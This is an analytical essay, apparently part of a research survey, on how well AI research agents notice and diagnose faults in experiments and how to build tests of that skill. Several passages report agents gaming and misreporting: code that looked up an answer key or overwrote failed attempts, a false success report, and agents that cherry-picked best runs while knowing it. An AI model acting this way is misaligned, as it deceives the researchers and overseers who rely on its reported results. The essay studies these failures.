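Agents appeared better at finding faults in a much larger experiment. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for 12 weeks. Most of their experiments trained or tested small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code. In audits, agents recomputed the main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

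The agents also set up their own journal. When its reviewers were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

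Reviewers that saw only the text did much worse. They raised the right objection to 11 of 16 drafts with a known flaw, but also to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half the drafts were flawed, such an objection would raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to only 52%. The corrected versions described the limitation, and the reviewers apparently could not tell an admitted weakness from a hidden one. This fits the result from Luo and colleagues, whose auditors also needed the files.

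Checking a number against the code is only part of diagnosis. Of 552 summaries that reported a null result, 68% presented it as proof that there was no effect, the same mistake as in the detector project. Some agents recorded thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as data and explained them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself, even though the messages made the crashes obvious. Biologists in the laboratories Dunbar studied would probably have suspected the equipment first.

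These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. Finding a fault in someone else's finished study is easier than continuing to look for one in a result that seems to complete your own task. Most of the experiments were also small enough to rerun with little computing power, whereas some projects in *Into the Unknown* used eight powerful graphics processors. The community also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of its studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so its agents had less reason to protect a positive result.

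### Diagnosis, persistence or honesty?

Similar faults can have different causes. The table compares five of the cases by what the agent noticed and what it did next.

| Case | Noticed the problem? | Tested the cause? | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy forecast | Yes | No | The 22.4% margin in the abstract, its doubts in the review |
| Four missing runs | No | No | That all runs were complete |
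| Method below its targets | Yes | Tried improvements, then stopped | The shortfall |
| Shift detector | Not that its tests were weak | No | That no detector could work |
| PPO on simulated robots | Not stated | Not stated | A success that it had not achieved |

The missing runs and the shift detector are failures of diagnosis, since the agent didn't recognise that its evidence was unsound. The energy forecast looks more like a lack of persistence, because the agent saw the problem and could easily have investigated it. This resembles the gap that Li and Ho found, on simulated genetics data, between noticing a problem and acting on it. If that gap is as common as Fei and colleagues report, a test that asked agents only to spot flaws would overestimate their ability.

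More time alone does not seem to solve this problem. Lee and colleagues found that an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones. In the two main shadow evaluations, the agent left more than half of its model budget unspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol used up the same budget in just over two days and still ran experiments that were too weak. What an agent does with the time seems to matter more. In another of Fei and colleagues' cases, the agent was scored on its average across six problems. It correctly identified the problem that was lowering its average most, made one unsuccessful attempt at it, and then refined its solution to a problem on which it was already ahead. This raised the average by 0.07, whereas halving the deficit on the worst problem would have raised it by about 1.0.

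Dishonesty is harder to establish because it depends on what the agent knew. The PPO report was false, but it isn't clear whether the agent was being deceptive or had lost track of which runs had finished. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts at automated research, likewise describes agents declaring success despite obvious failures, which it calls overexcitement. InnovationEval, a study cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of dishonesty. Its agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their records show they were aware of it.

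However, Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' records and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results to support a better story. The misplaced numbers in *Into the Unknown* could be careless mistakes or self-serving ones. Checking whether they favor the agent's method could help show which, because careless mistakes should make the method look worse about as often as better.

Nobody planted the faults in these research projects, so graders had no independent record of what had gone wrong. They could often show that a number was unsupported or that an agent had ignored its own warning, but found it much harder to show that an agent had identified the right cause. In the energy forecast, for example, even the graders accepted that the network was broken, though they lacked the comparison that would have tested this.

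## Do agents notice when equipment or procedures go wrong during an experiment?

In a live experiment, an agent proposes a step, real or simulated equipment carries it out, and the agent uses the measurements to plan the next round. A fault can appear between rounds without warning. Suppose an agent is mixing dyes to match a target colour, and the robot's pipette starts delivering 90 microlitres of blue whenever the agent asks for 100. The next mixture comes out too pale. The recipe may have been wrong, the reading may be slightly off, or the pipette may have changed, and nobody has told the agent to consider the pipette. The agent has to notice the fault before it can attempt the other steps of diagnosis. Unlike an agent that reads finished data in OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, this agent can run another test, but each test uses up one of its remaining rounds.

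### A hidden pipetting error

In November 2026, the benchmark AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) put seven models in this position. Tong Xie, founder of the company Lüdong Zaowu, started the project, and universities in Sydney, Singapore, Lausanne and Berkeley led it. The exam is not the laboratory network of the same name.

Each model submits its proposals through a common interface, automated equipment at one of two sites mixes and measures the samples, and the model receives the results. DeepTech reports 4,079 real experiments and 46,626 minutes of equipment time, or about 11 minutes per experiment. The organisers mostly chose coloured and pH-sensitive solutions, which are cheap and give quick results but still involve pipetting errors and measurement noise. In most recipe tasks, a model had 12 rounds to reach its target.

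| Test | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match a colour with four ingredients | Real, Sydney | 3 of 54 runs met the strict standard |
| The corresponding task | Real, Singapore | 15 runs met it |
| Match a colour with eight ingredients | Real | 0 of 54 runs met it |
| Recover from a hidden pipetting error | Real | 12 of 20 runs returned to the target range |
| Match a target while avoiding forbidden results | Simulated | No run passed |

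In the fourth test, the organisers introduced a pipetting error partway through a task without telling the model. The error took effect in 20 runs, and the models got back to the target range in 12 of them. This success rate shouldn't be compared with the 3 in 54 for matching a colour, because returning to the target range appears to be a looser requirement.

A model can compensate for an equipment error without identifying it. For example, if it keeps asking for more blue until the colour looks right, it will end up requesting about 111 microlitres and receiving 100. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that the models did try to compensate for the error but showed little sign of identifying an equipment problem or asking for calibration. If the interface let them submit only recipes, compensating may have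 been the best they could do.

Compensating for the faulty pipette is enough to match a colour on one machine, but it leaves a misleading record. The recorded recipe for the target colour would include 111 microlitres of blue, and it would fail in another laboratory or once someone repaired the pipette.

### Claude retested, Kimi blamed noise

The round-by-round records are more informative than the recovery rate. In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a clearly different result, and concluded that the state of the system had changed. This was a good test because, unlike the repeat of the failed PCR considered earlier, it used a recipe with a known result. A bad new recipe cannot explain why an old one now behaves differently.

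But Claude then kept using data from before and after the change together, and recovered only in the last round. In the dye example, suppose the agent has six readings from when the pipette delivered 100% of the requested volume and two from after it fell to 90%. Averaging all eight suggests that the pipette delivers 97.5%, so the agent corrects for only a quarter of the error. Each new reading improves the estimate a little, but the old ones keep it too high.

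Claude therefore noticed the problem, chose an informative test and drew a sound conclusion from it, but then didn't use that conclusion in the repair. A score based only on the final result would count the run as a success, though it would have counted the same reasoning as a failure if the run had been one round shorter.

Kimi also noticed that its results were inconsistent, but it attributed this to instability or noise and never recovered. Noise was a reasonable suspicion because real measurements vary, but Kimi was wrong to settle on it without enough evidence. If the mismatch was noise, further repeats of the old recipe should scatter around the original result. If the equipment had changed, they should cluster around the new one. There is no sign that Kimi distinguished between these explanations.

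Gemini had the best score for optimisation before the equipment changed, yet it recovered in none of its three disturbed runs. The outcome alone doesn't show which step went wrong. A strong optimiser could do worse here if it relies heavily on its earlier readings, because the fault makes those readings misleading. Gemini might also have been unlucky. If every run had a 60% chance of recovery, a model would fail all three of its runs about 6% of the time, and there would be a 37% chance of this happening to at least one of the seven models.

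The overall recovery rate is uncertain too. Twelve successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%, even if the runs are independent. The cases show what can go wrong, but there are far too few to rank the models by their skill at diagnosis.

### When a test is worth a round

An agent with 12 rounds can't keep checking its pipette. Each check costs about 8% of the budget, and in a run without a fault, it brings the agent no closer to the target. Whether a test is worth running depends on what the agent would do with the result. Let *P*(*r*) be the probability of result *r*, and let *U*(*a*, *r*) be the expected payoff of action *a* if the test would give that result. Before subtracting its cost, the test is worth

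Σ *P*(*r*) max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*a*, *r*) − max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ *P*(*r*) *U*(*a*, *r*).

The first term is the expected payoff when the agent can choose its action after seeing the result, and the second is the best it can expect by choosing beforehand.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the pipette has changed. If the agent keeps its old data, it has an 80% chance of reaching the target when the pipette is fine and a 10% chance when it isn't. If it starts afresh, its chance is 50% either way. Without a test, it should keep the old data, which gives it a 59% chance overall. A test that reliably reveals the state of the pipette raises this to

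0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%,

because the agent can then discard the old data only when it needs to. An agent that runs the test and keeps the old data regardless still has a 59% chance, and it has spent a round. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Claude's retest gained it less than it could have. The expected information gain used earlier to choose PCR controls would give the test full credit in both cases, since it measures what the agent learns and not what it does next.

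### From the simulator to the laboratory

Each AISLE site has a digital twin, a simulation of its equipment, where a model can try out recipes before sending them to the real machines. Measurements from the real machines help correct the simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. The other models also generally did better in simulation.

The 74-point gap should not be attributed entirely to failures of reasoning, because even a perfect recipe will sometimes miss a strict target if the pipette and colour sensor are a little noisy. If each ingredient adds an independent error of the same size to the final colour, going from four ingredients to eight raises the typical total error by about 41% (a factor of √2). This could be one reason nobody met the standard with eight ingredients, although finding the right recipe is also harder when there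 are more quantities to choose.

The models met the standard five times as often in Singapore as in Sydney on corresponding tasks, which also suggests that the equipment affected the results. To find out how much of the gap is due to the agents, the organisers could run a recipe known to be correct many times at each site. If it passed only a third of the time in Sydney, a model's 6% pass rate there would look much less bad.

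Some other tasks involved physical difficulties that a simulation can easily miss. When the models had to dispense a measured amount of resin, their overall pass rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin got thicker. Thick liquid clings to a pipette tip, so the amount dispensed can differ from the amount requested. An experienced technician would expect this and slow the pipette down. A model can partly anticipate this problem from general knowledge, which it can't do when a pipette changes halfway through a run.

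The gap may also make faults harder to notice. If real results often differ from what the simulation predicts, one more difference is weak evidence of a fault. An agent would first need to learn how large the difference usually is.

Models can ignore failed predictions even when no equipment could have caused the error. In AISLE's simulated safety test, the organisers told each model in advance which results were forbidden. GLM predicted that a new recipe would give a colour difference of about 1.02 and stay within the limits, but the simulator returned about 1.97. In the next round, the model again predicted a safe result and was again wrong, which ended the run. After the first miss, it should have treated its prediction method as unreliable, or at least left a wider margin.

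GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 41.19 out of 100, among the models that completed every part of the real-equipment exam. It is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 for optimisation in simulation, but only 24.98 for safety. The drop from 90.74 to 16.46 is a good reason not to use Astra's optimisation score to predict how it would do on real equipment.

### The pipette tip that touched the floor

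Google has published a case of a fault that nobody introduced deliberately. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, software that connects an agent to laboratory robots. VERID keeps a live record of the equipment and its contents and simulates every block of instructions before the robot runs it.

The simulator is good at catching plans that cannot work. When an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once, the simulator rejected the move because the tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to seven tips. But the simulator mainly tracks things like volumes, tips and positions. It doesn't model everything that liquids do, so a plan can pass the simulation and still go wrong in practice.

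This happened when an agent had to dilute four dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time. It used the default setting, which placed the pipette tips at the very bottom of each well. Each step reduced the measured concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 for three of the dyes, and 1.6 to 1.8 for the blue one. These errors compound, so at a factor of 1.45 per step, the last well would be about 34 times as concentrated as intended. Results also varied widely between wells that should have been the same.

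The agent noticed both problems and suggested that the liquids weren't mixing well enough. A human operator then watched side-view video of the wells and found two faults. Dispensing and mixing at the bottom left a dense layer of dye there, so 68–70% of the dye passed to the next well instead of half. Some tips were also pressing against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them.

The agent's explanation was incomplete. Poor mixing was part of the problem, but it didn't explain why matching wells differed so much, and the agent didn't identify the height of the tips as the cause. More mixing at the same height probably wouldn't have fixed the problem. After the operator found the cause, the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed liquid between the bottom and top of the well. The average reduction per step rose to between 1.92 and 1.99, close to the intended 2, and the differences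 between matching wells nearly disappeared. These results confirmed that the repair worked, but they don't show how much each change contributed because the agent changed the height and the mixing together.

During the repeat run, an instrument error stopped the measurement after the robot had finished pipetting. The agent moved the plate out of the reader, calibrated the empty chamber and completed the readings without starting again. As in computational research, it handled a fault that produced an error message better than one that spoiled the data without producing one. But these are single incidents from case studies that Google chose to demonstrate its software. In another of these case studies, Delley and colleagues report that an agent traced the causes of problems by itself, while a human only decided which limitations were worth fixing.

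### Faults from laboratory records

*TwinLab-Bench* tests this kind of investigation on a larger scale, with 52 tasks based on real laboratory records. Most tasks come directly from those records, without any added fault. In some, the laboratory ran into a problem and later solved it, and in others, someone found the problem by reanalysing the data. For example, one laboratory had a protein reading that came from soap in the buffer rather than its cells.

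The agent receives what the laboratory knew at a certain date, including its notes, raw data and provisional conclusions. It then describes experiments in ordinary language to a second agent, which plays the laboratory. The second agent returns the recorded result if the records contain the experiment. Otherwise, it uses programs that estimate the result from the laboratory's data. The budget is usually one to three times what an expert's approach would use.

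This arrangement is more trustworthy than asking a language model to make up results. When the builders repeated requests that real laboratories had made, a language model with only the task description departed from the record 41% of the time, compared with 2% for the agent with the records and programs. In a separate check on three tasks, the builders hid some recorded conditions and rebuilt the programs without them. The median error was 2.47% for hidden conditions outside the range of the remaining ones and 0.74% for those inside it.

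Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score of 13 models, with 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. A run gets zero unless it earns full marks on every core item, so a score of 45 doesn't mean the model got 45% of its decisions right.

Recall explains little of these scores. In a test without tools, Opus 5.5 could not recall the source's conclusion for any of the 52 tasks, and it worked out the answer without data for only two. The builders also changed the hidden cause in some tasks while leaving the written materials the same. In 8 of the 10 cases they could judge, the agent's conclusion matched the new cause, so it was responding to its experiments. Two models passed no tasks when they had no budget for experiments, but this result is less informative. Many marks require evidence the agent gathered during the run, so an agent without experiments could fail even with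 the right answer.

Opus 5.5 scored zero on 16 of the tasks that required experiments. In seven of them, it accepted an explanation without testing it. In four, it chose a procedure on weak early evidence, and in one, it used up a scarce material too soon. In the other four, it misread results or reported them badly. This breakdown covers only one model, but Kimi also settled on a plausible cause too early in its run.

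One of the tasks closely resembles AISLE's hidden error. A test for sugar in oysters gave results about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microlitre sample transfer. That step delivered only about 70% of the intended amount, which could account for the whole shortfall. A better test would have been to dilute the sample tenfold and transfer ten microlitres instead. The amount of sugar should be the same, so a higher reading would suggest that the one-microlitre transfer was the problem.

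The task had already supplied the suspicious result, so the agent's failure was in choosing the right test. Most of the benchmark's tasks similarly give the agent a reason to be suspicious from the start, by asking it to review a laboratory's claims or investigate a known problem. In AISLE, the models had to recognize without prompting that something might be wrong.

The builders also asked Opus 5.5 to write a plan before each run and compared it with what the model did. The model earned 87% of the available marks on key decisions that the plan stated in full and 62% on those it didn't mention, so it seems to have worked out many of the right steps only once it had results to respond to. A written troubleshooting question would have missed this ability. It would also have missed some failures, because in nine cases the model carried out a good decision as planned and then lost marks when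 it interpreted or reported the results.

More experiments would not have solved most of these problems. Only 8 of Opus 5.5's 21 failed runs used at least 90% of the budget, and doubling the budget for those 8 turned 2 of them into passes.

### Does a changed outcome change the next action?

Before an agent can diagnose a fault, its behaviour has to depend on what happened and not just on what it planned. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, tests this with pairs of situations that have the same goal and rule but different evidence. Suppose a robot has to add weights to a balance until the reading is 200 grams. It should add 50 grams if the reading is 150, and 20 grams if the reading is 180. A robot that follows a memorised sequence can get at most one of these right.

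The benchmark scores the choice of action separately from its physical execution. This distinguishes a robot that picks the right weight but drops it from one that places the wrong weight, though both fail the task. Researchers can also restart from the same point and give the robot one kind of help, such as telling it the correct next step or where an object is. If the robot then succeeds, they have a better idea of what it lacked.

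Early results cover only the weighing task. A system that used a GPT model to control the robot chose the right weight in all ten trials and completed the task in eight. Ten correct choices out of ten are encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of correct choices of about 70%. The system was also slow because it deliberated for a long time. Some vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, moved weights successfully but picked the wrong ones.

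The weighing task requires little diagnosis because the balance is reliable. If the balance were sometimes wrong, a reading of 150 grams after the robot had placed 200 grams could mean that a weight had missed the pan or that the balance needed calibration. The robot would have to look at the pan or try a known weight to find out which.

Agents sometimes make an even more basic mistake and proceed as though an action has worked when it hasn't. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 kinds of physical task, many of them simulated, including pipetting and dilution in an automated biology laboratory. It lists "hallucinated state changes" and poor recovery from unexpected outcomes among the common failures. If an agent proceeds as though the robot has added a reagent when it hasn't, the agent can misinterpret later results. In the biology laboratory, four OpenAI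 models averaged between 71% and 76%, so they handled much of the procedure correctly.

In SlowLab, Feng's simulated greenhouse, the agents took measurements in the middle of the growing season, but these never changed what they planted. By the formula above, a measurement that cannot change any decision has no value. The agents may have had good reason to keep to their plans if the plants were doing as expected. A pair of runs like those in Labference, identical except that one gives a healthy mid-season reading and the other a poor one, would help show whether they did. If the agent planted the same thing after both readings, it would be taking measurements without using them.

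## How could a test of failure diagnosis be built and checked?

A test of diagnosis needs failed experiments with known causes. Its builders can plant faults, so they know the cause, but the resulting failures may be unlike those in an ordinary laboratory. They can also collect natural failures, which are realistic, but often nobody established what caused them.

### Planted and natural faults compared

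*LabCompiler*'s benchmark of written protocols includes both planted and natural errors. For the planted errors, the builders introduced one error into each of a set of sound protocols. The resulting 2,000 test protocols are split evenly between four types of error: a wrong value or reagent, a missing step, two steps that contradict each other, and an instruction too vague to follow. For the natural errors, experts reviewed protocols by teams in the iGEM competition and picked out 259 with a genuine mistake. A model had to name the type of error and repair the protocol. *LabCompiler* reports results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own, in a harness that checks and revises each repair, and in that harness with notes drawn from 400 other planted errors.

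*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) made a similar comparison for data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. In one planted fault, a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates, so a company's daily revenue reads $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The natural faults came from real users' database problems.

| Task | System | Planted faults | Natural faults |
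|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of protocol error | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| | With the harness | 66.9% | 54.4% |
| | With the harness and notes | 77.6% | 76.8% |
| Repair the protocol (out of 100) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| | With the harness | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| | With the harness and notes | 54.0 | 55.5 |
| Find the fault in a data pipeline | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
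| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% |

For protocols, results on planted errors predicted results on natural ones fairly well. The three systems ranked in the same order on both sets, and their repair scores differed by less than four points. The notes came entirely from planted errors, yet they helped more with natural errors (22 points on naming the type) than with planted ones (11 points). But the natural set probably leaves out the messiest cases, because the experts kept a protocol only if they could identify one main defect and defend a correction.

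On pipelines, the models again ranked in the same order on planted and natural faults, but the gaps between them were very different. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 41% of the planted faults but only 2 of 40 natural ones, so its planted score was a poor guide to its natural one. The two sets contained different kinds of fault. In a smaller sample that Kwok and colleagues examined, nearly all the natural incidents were queries that ran without an error but did not do what the user wanted, whereas the planted faults included duplicated records and renamed columns. The matching order could also be luck, since three models would rank the same way by chance one time in six.

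Planted faults may therefore be adequate for ranking agents but poor for predicting how often an agent will succeed in practice. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), a thesis on faults in large software systems, likewise warns that results on synthetic data often don't reflect results on real systems.

### Making sure a planted fault is a fair one

Software engineers have planted faults for longer than the builders of laboratory benchmarks have, and their experience shows that a planted fault may leave no evidence to find. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) screened 542 fault cases and kept only 348. The rejected cases included 56 in which the data contained no evidence of the fault, 69 in which the system was already misbehaving or another fault occurred nearby, and eight with contradictory labels. Failing those cases would have made an agent look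 worse at diagnosis than it was.

The opposite problem is evidence that reveals the answer. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the tool that caused the fault appears in the evidence and counts as the right answer. A real system would contain no such tool. The laboratory equivalent would be a bench photograph showing a tube of spoiled enzyme labelled "spoiled".

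*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) points out that the same planted fault can vary in severity, duration and reach from one run to the next, depending on the state of the system at the time. Biological materials vary too. Halving an enzyme's activity may ruin one reaction but have no effect on another that had more enzyme than it needed. The test builder would have to run the altered and unaltered experiments side by side, several times each, and keep only the faults that reliably make a difference. That could easily take six or more experiments per item.

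Planting faults at the bench is expensive, but it allows a test to include faults that a written protocol would not show, such as swapped tubes or the hidden pipetting error in AISLE. The agent then has to find the fault from its effects.

Natural failures require a different check. A laboratory may have fixed its experiment by changing three things at once, or may have blamed a reagent because the next attempt worked. The most convincing test is to put the suspected fault back into the working experiment and see whether the failure returns. Kwok and colleagues do this with software, keeping a real incident only if the version before the fix reproduces the problem and the version after it does not. A laboratory could do the same with its best-documented failures, whose causes would then be as well established as those of planted ones. This would require extra experiments and exclude failures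 nobody can reproduce, some of which are among the hardest to diagnose.

Some natural failures also have no single cause, so a test needs a way to score partly correct answers. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which tests agents on past faults in heavy-vehicle software, uses a graded scale. An agent that misses the defect but names the right subsystem or a real contributing factor scores higher than one that names a plausible but wrong defect or only restates the symptom.

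### Why failed experiments are hard to find

Researchers rarely publish failed experiments. A paper needs a conclusion, and a reaction that yields nothing usually doesn't support one, because either the idea or the technique could be at fault. Once an experiment works, the methods section describes only the version that worked, since writing up the failed attempts would take time and bring little credit. Manufacturers' manuals and online forums do offer written advice, but it mostly covers common mistakes.

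A model is unlikely to have seen a failure in training that is recorded only in a laboratory's notebook, so contamination is less of a worry than with published results. The model will still know the usual explanations from manuals, so a test should include many failures that have some other cause.

The drawback is that usable records are hard to obtain. The builder has to persuade laboratories to share their notebooks, which may contain confidential work and may not record the cause of a failure. Companies that collect such records, such as Gamow Labs, can also sell tasks based on them instead of sharing them. The benefit also disappears if the builder publishes the items with their answers. Keeping most items private preserves it, but then outsiders cannot check the answers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a sample and let independent experts audit the rest.

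Past failures that are already public need more care. The record of a software fault often includes the repair and the discussion that led to it. To keep agents from reading these, *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* gives them the code from immediately before the fix and a limited amount of earlier history. Cutting off a laboratory notebook at the right date would work the same way, but neither cutoff would help if the model saw the repair in training. *LabCompiler*'s natural errors also come from public protocols, but the experts wrote the corrections for the benchmark, so a model could have seen the errors in training without seeing the corrections.

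### Scoring the diagnosis

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the options give the agent part of the diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83% of 108 multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions correctly in *LabCompiler*'s test, compared with 43.5% of the 108 questions that OpenAI converted to short answers. The two sets probably contain the same questions, and refusals explain only a small part of such gaps. A test of failure diagnosis should therefore require the agent to propose possible causes itself.

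It should also give a probability for each. If two agents name the wrong cause, one with 50% confidence and the other with certainty, the second is more likely to lead a laboratory to waste a month. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the agent gives to cause *i*, and let *o<sub>i</sub>* be 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others. The Brier score is

*B* = Σ (*q<sub>i</sub>* − *o<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>,

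and lower is better. A scoring rule is "proper" if an agent can expect its best score by reporting what it really believes. To see that this one is proper, suppose the agent believes that the probabilities are *p<sub>i</sub>*. Its expected score is then

Σ (*q<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup> + 1 − Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>.

The agent controls only the first term, which is smallest when every *q<sub>i</sub>* equals *p<sub>i</sub>*. With the probabilities from the earlier PCR example (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), an agent that reports them honestly has an expected score of 0.62, while one that claims to be certain of the most common cause has an expected score of 1.00. Marking only the top answer would give both agents 50%. The list also needs an entry for "something else", because an agent that divides all its probability among three familiar causes leaves none for a fourth.

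Because a correct answer can be a lucky guess, Kwok and colleagues check whether the agent looked at the evidence. They count a correct diagnosis as supported if the agent inspected at least half of the items on an accepted path from the fault to the symptom. Seven models found the right cause in 48% of runs on average, and about 18% of these correct answers were unsupported. All of the unsupported answers came from failures with an explicit symptom, such as an error message, and none came from failures where the data were silently wrong.

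However, an agent can look at evidence without using it. In a small follow-up, Kwok and colleagues hid the contents of the relevant items as the agent opened them, and only 2 of 17 supported diagnoses changed. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere, or it may have already settled on its answer. Kwok and colleagues also found that in 7 of 64 tasks, an agent could follow a shortest route to the fault and still fail the check. A stronger test is to change the hidden cause but keep the written materials the same, as TwinLab-Bench did, and see whether the diagnosis changes with the cause.

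### Paying for tests and checking repairs

An agent that runs every possible test will usually find the cause, but few laboratories could afford it. One solution is to subtract a penalty from the agent's score for each test it runs. Suppose a correct diagnosis scores 1, agent A finds the cause 80% of the time with two tests, and agent B finds it 90% of the time with six. With a penalty of 0.05 per test, A averages 0.70 and B averages 0.60. With a penalty of 0.02, B scores slightly higher, 0.78 to 0.76. No single penalty suits every laboratory, but publishing each agent's success rate at several test budgets would let readers apply their own. Expected information gain can help judge the choice of an individual test, but it should not replace the result, as Claude's retest in AISLE showed.

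The test should score the repair separately from the diagnosis. With its notes, *LabCompiler*'s system correctly recognised 93.8% of the protocols that had a missing step, but scored 44.4 out of 100 for repairing them. It is much easier to notice that a step is missing than to work out what it was. Conversely, someone who replaces every reagent may repair an experiment without learning which one was bad.

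Any repair test also needs a control that does nothing. Kwok and colleagues included one in a separate set of 43 pipeline problems, and it passed the repair check 56% of the time because many of the pipelines showed no visible damage from the fault. GPT-5 also scored 56%, so without the control it would have appeared to fix more than half of the problems. Even an agent with the right answers passed only 72%. A biologist could run a similar control by repeating the failed experiment unchanged, since some failures are one-off slips.

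A simulator can check repairs more cheaply than a laboratory can, but in less detail. The simulator in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark on planning how to assemble DNA, stops at the first error that would block the plan, so it doesn't show whether a plan has one such error or three. Somebody should carry out the repair in a laboratory for at least a sample of items.

### Sound experiments and false alarms

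If every experiment in a test has failed, an agent can score well by suspecting all of them. *LabCompiler*'s benchmark has this weakness because every protocol in it contains exactly one error. A test can avoid this by including sound experiments as well and asking the agent which experiments need investigating.

Suppose that 20 of 100 experiments are faulty, and that an agent flags 90% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 18 faulty experiments and 16 sound ones, so only 18 of its 34 flags (53%) are right. A laboratory that followed up every flag would spend almost half its effort on sound experiments. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% would leave four false flags and make 82% of the flags right.

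How often an agent's flags are right depends on the share of experiments that are faulty as well as on the agent. If half of the 100 experiments were faulty, the original agent would make 45 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be right even though its judgement had not improved. A benchmark should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. A laboratory can then combine them with its own failure rate to estimate how often a flag would be right.

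Some of the sound experiments should have surprising results. Otherwise an agent could do well by flagging whatever looks odd. Some surprises are genuine, and the biologists Dunbar studied often reached that conclusion when a surprising result recurred. An agent that treated every surprise as a fault would dismiss discoveries. The best candidates are experiments whose surprising results other laboratories have since reproduced.

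*Causely* (2026), a demonstration by a company that sells software for finding faults in computer systems, shows how to match cases with and without a fault. It asked the same questions about a system with a planted payment fault and about an identical system without it. The company's product correctly reported no incident in the healthy system. A vendor's demonstration with one fault is little evidence about the product, but the matched pair is a good design because any difference between the agent's two answers must come from the fault or from chance.

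### The commonest cause as a baseline

Every test of diagnosis should report the score of a program that always names the commonest cause. In the PCR example, this program gets 50%. An agent with 60% has then covered only a fifth of the distance between the program and a perfect score:

(0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

When the test asks for probabilities, the equivalent program reports how often each cause occurs, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.62 in the same example. An agent that scores worse would do better to ignore the experiment and report those frequencies. The builder should calculate the frequencies from a separate set of failures, so that the program doesn't use information from the test.

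*LabCompiler* makes each type of planted error equally common, which reduces the score of such a program to 25%. The harness with notes scored far higher, at 77.6%. But equal frequencies also make it less useful to know what usually goes wrong, and that knowledge is part of diagnosis. An agent that knows well how often enzymes fail would gain nothing from this on a balanced test, and might even lose marks. A test builder could report results for both a balanced set and a set with natural frequencies, since the difference would indicate how much the agent relies on such knowledge.

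### How many failures a test needs

A small test can't measure much. If an agent passes a fraction *s* of *n* independent tasks, the 95% interval around its score extends roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

on either side. With 20 pass-or-fail tasks and a score near 40%, that is about 21 points, so the agent's true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 61%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 tasks. If each task requires six experiments to confirm the fault, the builder would have to run more than 2,000 experiments.

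Partial credit makes a benchmark's overall score more precise, because scores on individual tasks vary less than they would if each had to be 0 or 100. LabBench also has 20 tasks, but because each has many criteria, the interval that Reilly and colleagues give for GPT-6 Astra's score is only about 7 points either way. This precision is only useful if the criteria measure diagnosis. Adding ten easy marks for describing the data would narrow the interval but make the score a less relevant measure of diagnosis.

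Several faults planted in the same experiment aren't independent either, because an agent that understands the experiment may find them all. Kwok and colleagues allowed for this by treating the 13 software environments in their main test as the units when they calculated intervals. This widens the interval around GPT-5.6 Sol's 68.8%, based on 128 runs, from about 8 points either way to about 12, which is the precision that roughly 56 independent runs would give.

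The two error rates need separate samples. In the example with 20 faulty experiments, a detection rate of 90% has a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. The false-alarm rate, based on 80 sound experiments, is accurate to within about 9 percentage points. Comparing two agents takes fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

### Does the test predict anything?

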